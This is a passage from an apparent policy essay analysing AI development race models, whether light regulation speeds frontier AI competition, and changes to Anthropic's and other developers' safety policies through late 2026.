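With a risk of 50% and *s* at 1.5, the expected fine must be above 20.8% of the prize. If the authorities catch only one careless developer in four, the actual fine must be above about 83% of the prize. It must be larger still if a disaster would leave the developer unable to pay, because the threat of a fine then matters only if there is no disaster.

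| Risk of disaster | Expected fine needed, if developers always pay | If ruined developers pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% of the prize | 54% |
| 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 21% | 42% |
| 70% | 6% | 19% |

The fine needed falls as the risk rises, because the prospect of disaster already discourages carelessness, so a flat fine need not cause over-regulation. If developers always pay, an expected fine of *1/(2s)*, or a third of the prize here, makes competition select safety at exactly the risk level at which safety becomes better for the group. A smaller fine leaves some harmful carelessness, and a larger one starts to suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone.

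A regulator would need to know the prize and the speed advantage to set this fine, and it will know neither precisely. The amounts would be very large, though. For a prize of $10 billion and a risk of 50%, the expected fine is about $2.1 billion, far above New York's $3 million maximum.

### Punishments, rewards and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens if careful developers can punish careless rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. Punishing a rival also slows the developer who does it.

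Punishment works well in the middle zone, even when it greatly slows the developer who imposes it. If it slows both developers equally and by enough to stop the careless one altogether, safe behavior prevails throughout that zone. But a punishment that has a strong effect and barely slows the punisher also suppresses carelessness at low risk, where carelessness would benefit the group. Sanctions that ignore the level of risk can therefore over-regulate.

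Rewards avoid this problem. In the same paper, some careful developers slow themselves down to help other careful ones move faster. With *s* at 1.5, a reward that adds 1 to a rival's speed and subtracts 0.5 from the giver's lets reward-givers hold their own against careless developers at risks above 67% instead of 78%. Rewards did no harm in the innovation zone, but in the middle zone they usually reduced carelessness less than punishment did. Givers remain rare because careful developers that accept rewards without giving any do better. Government funding would avoid that difficulty, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

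Han and colleagues suggest using rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high. This is reasonable if the worst that carelessness can cause is a failed company, but if it could cause a much larger disaster, uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason to rely on rewards, the weaker tool.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a third method. Before the race, each developer can offer to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both sign. A rival or an institution can punish a developer that signs and then cuts safety, but a developer that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment.

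The pledges produced good results in all three zones. A simplified comparison that ignores cheating and the small cost of signing helps explain why. Two developers that sign and keep their word earn ½ each. If one refuses, the one willing to sign becomes careless too, and both earn (1 − *r*)*s*/2. Carelessness had been so attractive because it gave an easy win over a careful rival, and refusing to sign no longer brings that win. Signing is better exactly when *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is also when safety is better for the group.

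These pledges can be enforced, unlike the usual voluntary commitments. In that respect they resemble New York's safety frameworks, except that large developers there must publish one. When punishment was weak, some developers in the model signed and cheated.

The method also relies on careful developers responding to a refusal by becoming careless. This threat may work, but carrying it out would be alarming if a disaster could hurt people outside the race.

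### If the disaster hits everyone

In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the careless developer. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a careful rival loses some or all of its earnings, and found the same thresholds when the prize far outweighs other earnings. This offers limited reassurance. The thresholds stay the same because a careful developer facing a careless one has already lost the prize and has very little left to lose in a disaster.

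The public is missing from both versions. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders *h* times what it costs the careless developer. Adding this loss to the model, which Han and colleagues do not do, makes safety better for society when

*r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)*.

If a disaster costs outsiders nine times as much as the developer, the threshold with *s* at 1.5 falls from 33% to about 3%. Competition still leads developers to choose safety only above 78%, because they ignore the public's loss. A rule then does harm only when the risk of disaster is below about 3%, and is needed from there up to 78%. The result depends heavily on who would suffer in a disaster, so anyone who uses these models to warn of over-regulation should say who that is.

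Developers may restrain themselves if a disaster would also destroy their own future profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, and the top development speed is set at 1. When the more advanced firm develops beyond what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The outcome depends on that risk, on the rate *α* at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and on the rate *β* at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows.

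If the disaster rate is constant once the firms pass the safe level, they always race when that rate is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, and racing is no longer stable when it is above *(1 − g)α*. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms may race or keep to a safe pace. Both would prefer the safe pace, but neither can secure it just by slowing down, because the other may keep racing. In this range, a law could have a large effect just by convincing each firm that its rival will slow down too. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own profits, so they may race even when the public would want them to stop.

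*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also assumes that a catastrophe destroys every developer's future profits, so each developer bears only part of the danger it creates. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the chance would be 47%.

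The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that developers would move at that speed, so the model can't show that they will. It is more useful for separating the causes of a race. If each developer counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be 33%. If the prize stopped depending on speed but developers still counted only their share of the danger, it would be 12%. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would therefore help, but much of the racing would remain.

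These newer models also complicate Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, and hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to maintain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Gan finds that if developers published all their research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. Real publication would be slower and less complete, and foreign rivals could use the findings too. A regulator with access to developers' internal models might be able to check that no developer is secretly speeding up, without telling each company exactly how close its rivals are.

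### How much being first is worth

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that is even slightly faster wins the whole prize. If carelessness gives almost no speed advantage (*s* just above 1), competition still selects safety only when the risk is above about 67%. If it gives none (*s* = 1), the developers finish together and competition selects safety at any risk above zero. That jump in the threshold, from zero to about 67%, is not realistic for AI products, since customers can switch to a better model a month later.

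Gan models a less extreme contest. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to speed, racing developers take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. The value of a head start is therefore one of the most important things to measure before concluding that light rules will lead developers to cut safety.

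*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is always the best response to a rival. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that could keep its rivals from racing by slowing down would have a selfish reason to do so. Slowing down would have this effect only if the rivals could see it and cared about the danger.

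The premise that safety takes time is more plausible, but it isn't always true. A developer can speed up safety work by hiring more testers or by using computing power that would otherwise have served customers, which costs money instead of time. Finding a serious fault early can save time if the developer would otherwise have to withdraw the product after release. None of these race models includes safety work that speeds up development, so they may overstate how far a careful developer falls behind.

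### If developers are unequal

Real developers differ in skill, money and influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues put Han and colleagues' race on networks where each developer competes only with its neighbours. When every developer had the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few had far more neighbours than the rest, carelessness became much less common and there was less need for regulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could concentrate on the best-connected developers and let their example spread.

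The simulations included between 100 and 1,024 developers, though. The result may apply to the thousands of companies that build products on AI models, but there are too few frontier developers to form such a network.

Inequality between competitors can also make a race worse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simple race game chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. A regulator that watches only the leader could therefore miss the company most tempted to cut safety. People playing a game have much less at stake than a company's board, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

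Language models are a poor substitute for people in such experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading models played races lasting nine rounds on average and followed more extreme strategies than humans did.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other, and finds that self-interest can lead them to stop developing superintelligence. Much depends on how bad it is to come second. If the loser of a safe race does nearly as well as the winner, neither country has much reason to risk disaster. The same should be true of companies, and a government could reduce what they lose by coming second, for example by splitting large public contracts among several suppliers.

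### If rules are weak or cover only some developers

A regulator may catch careless developers without changing their behaviour. In Han and colleagues' original model, a careless developer that is caught loses its income for that round but stays in the race. When the prize for winning is much larger than the income from each round, losing that income doesn't change the thresholds, however often the regulator catches the developer. To change the result, a penalty has to reduce what the developer expects to gain from the prize, for example by delaying its release or taking a large share of its eventual profit.

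Developers can also respond to a safety duty by racing harder. In Gan's model, they normally spend 5% of their computing power on safety. A rule that raises this to 25% makes development safer at any given speed, so they increase the share they spend on advancing their models from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but a rule on speed that applied to all developers would bring it down to about 4%. A government that requires more testing should therefore watch whether developers start releasing models faster.

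*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out a further weakness of national laws. Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country, but this is hard across borders. In Gan's model of three developers, restraint by one achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one slows down slightly, the others do not respond at all under Gan's main assumptions, and if it slows down a lot, they slow only part of the way. The result is harsher in Han and colleagues' simpler model of two developers. If a law forces only one to be careful, the other becomes no safer, and it wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster.

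## Testing whether light rules cause a race: what countries show

To test whether real rules change how developers behave, researchers need a government that changed its stance, a measure of racing from before and after the change, and a similar country that didn't change. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake the effects of other events at the time for effects of the policy.

The best measure of a race would be the time developers spend testing a model before release, but few companies publish it. Release dates are public, but a company may release more often because it has more money or better tools, without testing any less. Investment totals mostly reflect expected profits, and a few deals can change them substantially. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that mega-deals made up about 73% of global AI investment value. IT infrastructure appeared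 to take 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but the share fell to 28% when the analysis counted only EU members.

The claim that light rules cause a race can mean several things:

- **They start one.** Countries with light rules should then have races, and countries with binding rules should not.
- **They speed one up.** Developers should then move faster after a government relaxes its rules than the earlier trend would predict.
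- **They remove a brake.** The pace need not change when the rules go, but nothing stops a developer that wants to cut its testing.

### The United States in 2025

Few governments have moved towards light AI rules as clearly as the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that July the White House published an AI action plan called "Winning the Race".

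Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew by roughly 65% both in the year before the change and in the year after it. It rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to about $245 billion in 2024 and a little over $400 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023.

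Progress in AI capabilities did speed up, but before the policy changed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several possible trends on four measures and finds an acceleration on three. The acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first such model, OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

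SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts major models since early 2023 and finds that Anthropic roughly tripled its yearly release rate and OpenAI more than doubled its own. Google's rate stayed flat until 2026, and Meta's fell. All four companies faced the same federal policy, so it can't explain why their rates diverged. The counts depend on what qualifies as a major model. SwiftAlerts records none from Meta in the year to June 2026, but Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark as a major release in April 2026.

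The Cravath newsletter also reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $25 billion in early 2026, and that Anthropic's had just overtaken it. OpenAI had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Companies in that position have good reason to hurry, whoever is president.

OpenAI's shorter safety tests are weaker evidence against light rules than they first appear. In April 2025, three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that GPT-4 had received six months of testing, but those months began in 2022, before any federal rule covered such models. In July 2024, the Washington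 Post reported that OpenAI had limited its tests of GPT-4o to about a week that May, while the order applied. The order required developers to report their results but didn't say how long they had to test, so revoking it removed only a weak constraint on testing time.

The new policy also combined light rules with active help. The day after the inauguration, the White House hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI, and the action plan promised faster permits. So even a sharp jump in 2025 would not have shown that the absence of rules caused it.

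### What happened when American rules tightened

In 2026 policy moved the other way. California's frontier law took effect in January, and in June Trump issued an order asking developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, although sharing is voluntary.

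Developers did not slow down. The best score on Epoch AI's index was about 162 when the order came out and 174 in November, according to Globaia, a site that tracks the index. The score rose 12 points in about five months, compared with a recent trend of 14 or 15 a year. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* shows an average of about 20 new models a month in the six months before June and 34 a month from July to November. This count is weak evidence because it includes many small models that the order was not meant to cover.

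So competition can continue, and even speed up, while a government adds mild rules. Neither California's law nor the June order sets a minimum amount of testing, and a developer could decline Washington's request, so these cases don't show that a strict law would have no effect.

### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain has kept its AI rules light throughout, but its only large frontier developer is Google DeepMind, which is American-owned. If light rules were enough to start a race, Britain should have had one by now. British policy hardly matters to companies in California, but if that explains why Britain has had no race, then light rules matter only where developers already are, and something else must explain why they are there.

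China has binding rules and fierce competition. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (2026) lists eight flagship models released between 12 and 30 April 2026. Four came from Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax), three from American ones and one from Mistral in France. Binding AI rules of some kind were in force in China, California and the EU at the time, and they did not prevent these launches.

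Chinese developers are also close behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. But because China's rules apply to services offered to the public, a developer can obey them and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. American export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese developers more than China's AI rules have.

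American companies were ahead in AI long before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models started only in August 2025. The EU's binding rules therefore don't explain well why it has few frontier developers, though it is the favourite example of people who think regulation kills innovation.

Money, energy and market size are plausible alternative explanations. Training a frontier model takes enormous investment, and the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) recommends strengthening Europe's capital base. Mario Draghi's 2024 report found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, note that Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. They also point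 to its smaller venture capital markets and differing national legal systems, which make it harder for start-ups to grow across the bloc.

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, tried to measure how such causes affect research and development (R&D) spending as a share of the economy, using figures for 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap between the EU and the United States, the mix of industries for 48%, and regulation for less than 2%. The paper's shares overlap and add up to more than 150%, so they can't be read as separate parts of the gap. The result is a reason to doubt that regulation explains most of the gap, but the 2% figure is weak evidence about the AI Act because the regulation index covers product markets in general, not AI or data law.

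Britain is a useful check because it has lighter AI rules than the EU but, like the EU, has expensive electricity and less capital than the United States. It too has few frontier developers.

| Place | Binding AI rules for developers | Competition among home-grown frontier developers | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal reporting rule until January 2025; state law since 2026 | Intense throughout | Capital, computing power, expected profits |
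| Britain | None specific to frontier models | Almost none, apart from American-owned Google DeepMind | Less capital, expensive electricity |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Intense, a few months behind the United States | Large home market, state support, American chip controls |
| European Union | Yes, for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Little, mainly Mistral | Less capital, expensive electricity, fragmented markets |

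Comparing four places is enough to rule out a simple claim, but they differ in too many ways to show how much a law speeds up or slows down development.

### What regulation does to innovation

Economists have much better data on other kinds of regulation than on AI laws. Their studies can help test whether light rules can accelerate a race, because if binding rules slow innovation, lifting or avoiding them should speed it up. The most studied case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

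Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, European ventures had 26% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that use more data with those that use less. Financing rounds with American investors but no EU ones fell by 19% in the European industries that use more data, relative to the comparison groups.

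The effect on phone apps was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. Fewer successful apps were launched too, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is, so the study lacked a clean group of unaffected apps for comparison.

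These costs are serious, but they fell mainly on small companies and cheap products. A compliance bill large enough to make a hobbyist withdraw an app would be negligible for a company that can raise $122 billion. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant decline. A frontier law could still discourage challengers that might one day compete with today's leading companies, especially challengers that need American investors. A month's delay would matter much more to the leading companies than paperwork would, and the GDPR studies don't measure the effect of such a delay.

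French companies face extra labour rules once they have 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that companies just below that size innovated less, apparently to avoid growing past it. They estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. The loss was confined to incremental patents, because companies that grew past the threshold wanted an invention big enough to justify the extra rules. Today's frontier developers are far too large to stay below a revenue threshold, so this finding applies better to the companies just behind them.

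Strict rules can also encourage innovation. The economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental standards lead companies to invent things that more than repay the cost of complying. Tomić and Dragičević's review of the research finds some support for the claim that rules prompt inventions, but whether those inventions more than repay the cost is still contested.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies the argument to AI. Its best evidence comes from Britain's "sandbox" for financial technology, where companies try new products under a regulator's supervision. Participants raised 15% more money and were 50% more likely to raise any. But a sandbox gives companies help and often some flexibility, so it is a poor test of strict duties. The article also wrongly presents a survey of investors in digital assets as early data on AI regulation.

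There is little direct evidence on AI laws. Tomić and Dragičević report that core AI patents rose by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States between 2016–20 and the period after the AI Act. But that later period is only 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, three years before it became law. Many of the inventions must have been under way before the proposal. Tomić and Dragičević also could not separate the effects of regulation from those of the big EU funding programmes that accompanied the Act. And frontier developers can keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. The figures don't show that the Act reduced innovation, but they could show little about its effect on frontier models either way.

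According to Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, uncertainty about rules has a more consistent effect than the rules themselves. They cite a study of medical devices in which the first device of a new kind spent about a third longer in American approval than later ones, and the delay shrank when regulators published clear guidance. Device approval may be the closest parallel to testing frontier models before release. The leading developer would often be the first to bring a new capability to the regulator, so unclear tests could delay the leader and let rivals catch up. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Shen, 2025) links regulatory uncertainty about AI to higher expected returns on companies' shares, which means investors want more compensation for holding them.

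### Starting a race, speeding one up or removing a brake

The experience of Britain, China and the United States contradicts the claim that light rules start a race. Britain has light rules but no race. Developers in China compete intensely under binding rules. American developers were already competing hard, and at least one had cut its testing, before the federal government relaxed its policy.

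Light rules may speed up a race. The GDPR studies make this plausible for start-ups, but frontier developers show no clear sign of it. American spending grew at about the same rate before and after January 2025, and progress in capabilities had already sped up before then. A small effect could still exist, since a change of a few percentage points is very hard to see when spending grows by 65% a year.

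The claim that light rules remove a brake fits the evidence best. Under a light stance, no authority can make a developer test for longer, so OpenAI could cut its testing from six months to a few days without breaking an AI law. This version of the claim is also the least tested, because none of the four places has required a minimum testing period. Nobody knows how well such a requirement would slow a frontier developer.

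A minister should therefore not promise that an AI law will end the race. A more defensible claim is that a law can stop developers from cutting their testing below a set minimum. To find out whether it does, the government would need the dates when each developer began and finished testing each model, and it should start collecting them before the law takes effect.

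## Judging what happens to safety-focused developers without a law

In the simplest race models, a careful developer never wins against a careless one, but real developers have more choices. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and gave competition as one of its reasons. It still delayed its next model in November, though no law required it to.

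California's law already applied to Anthropic, but it lets developers choose most of what they promise. A careful developer therefore still can't count on its closest rivals to do comparable safety work.

### Lost lead time

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay. At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rise by about 1.6 points in six weeks.

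Anthropic argues that falling behind would also harm safety, because careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If so, a developer a few months behind the leader would still have plenty to study. The greater danger is losing the revenue that pays for the research, but that would probably take much longer than six weeks.

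Even if a government passes no AI law, existing laws may make it hard for two developers that both want to slow down to agree to do so. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He probably means competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

### Pressure from investors and staff

Investors didn't obviously react badly to this delay. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. The week before, the shares had been below their initial price of $83, so they must have recovered to about $91.50 before this rise. One morning's trading is weak evidence when the price is moving that much, and investors might react very differently to a six-month delay that let a rival release first.

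Many staff want the industry to slow down but doubt that their own employer can do it alone. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Signing required little sacrifice, and they did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

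Staff can also reward developers for being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, and people who care more about speed presumably go elsewhere. Developers could test the claim by comparing the reasons candidates give for accepting and refusing offers.

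### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need about 5–10% of its employees for the required security.

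A footnote contained an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay, all of which depend on its competitors. In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too, and by version 3.4, from July 2026, it promised to "strongly consider" doing so.

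| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause or withdraw the model | Delay while the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong protections | Pause or withdraw the model | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong protections | Pause by default, but Anthropic might lower its requirements | No promise to delay, but Anthropic may |
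| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause or withdraw the model | No promise to delay, but Anthropic may |

The last row probably matters most. Anthropic used to need a reason to relax its safeguards, but under the new text it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack. This lack of evidence is likely to be normal, because developers keep much of their safety work private.

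In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

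The policy document puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. But it says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore preparing for a future problem and had not already lost a race because of its promise. It also reported that it had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

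Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite but was writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says, however, that its main purpose was to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He also thinks it would usually be a mistake for one developer to slow down alone, because without convincing evidence of danger, others would see it as crying wolf.

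So the lack of rules explains only part of the change. Ambiguous tests would have been a problem under any law, but a law that held close rivals to the same standard would have removed much of the argument against pausing.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but would rather it say so openly than quietly break them later. A government that had relied on the 2025 text would have had no say in the change.

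### Clauses about rivals at other developers

OpenAI kept a similar way out. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- say publicly that it was making an adjustment
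- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective.

OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. A later OpenAI document, written for its legal duties in California and the EU, calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That suggests the clause is still in force, though OpenAI may have changed the wording.

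Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's framework, from the same month, also depended on rivals, though less obviously. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe, so a careless rival could make this test easier to pass if it had already released a model that could do the same. Either company may have revised its text since then.

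These clauses mean that one careless developer near the front can release several others from their promises. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows the decline but doesn't set a minimum, because the rival can cut its safeguards again. Conditional promises can also raise standards. Anthropic, for example, promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at no greater cost.

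A law that bound the least careful frontier developer could therefore also help other developers keep their safety promises. This is a better argument for legislation than the claim that careful companies can't survive without it, since Anthropic has survived.

Anyone checking what a law has achieved should also look at which document the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for their legal duties that is separate from their broader policy, so a company may be able to weaken the broader policy without changing what it has promised regulators.

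### Freedom to experiment with safety

A developer without detailed legal duties can drop a safety method that doesn't work. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic needed this freedom because its own rigid promises had misdirected some of its work. To meet its security standard, the company focused on preventing theft of model weights, particularly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that it neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. The next security level was so demanding that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope the deadline was far off. If a statute had fixed the same requirements in 2023, correcting them would have required a new law.

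But Karnofsky also believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a firm requirement made them cooperate. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

Some of these experiments have helped legislators, who now require safety frameworks that began as voluntary documents. This experience is a good reason not to write detailed safety methods into a statute. It is a much weaker objection to requiring incident reports or outside checks, because developers can try new methods while complying with both.

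### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends) and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that advance its models.

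On this evidence, Anthropic counts as safety-focused for this decision, because it gave up time and staff that it could have used to compete. Anthropic says pretraining would otherwise have begun in November. Outsiders can't verify this, but the independent evaluators now working inside the company might be able to.

Other pauses came earlier in the year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a security incident had forced the company to pause its model training. By early September Anthropic had also made temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

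The November delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone them by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The group expects more from a second measure, a waiting period before developers use each new frontier model for research that improves later models. Anthropic will wait 14 days, and Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of such waits.

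| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
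| 60–90-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 months for AI research and 3.5–5 months for white-collar work (Lifland) |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges.

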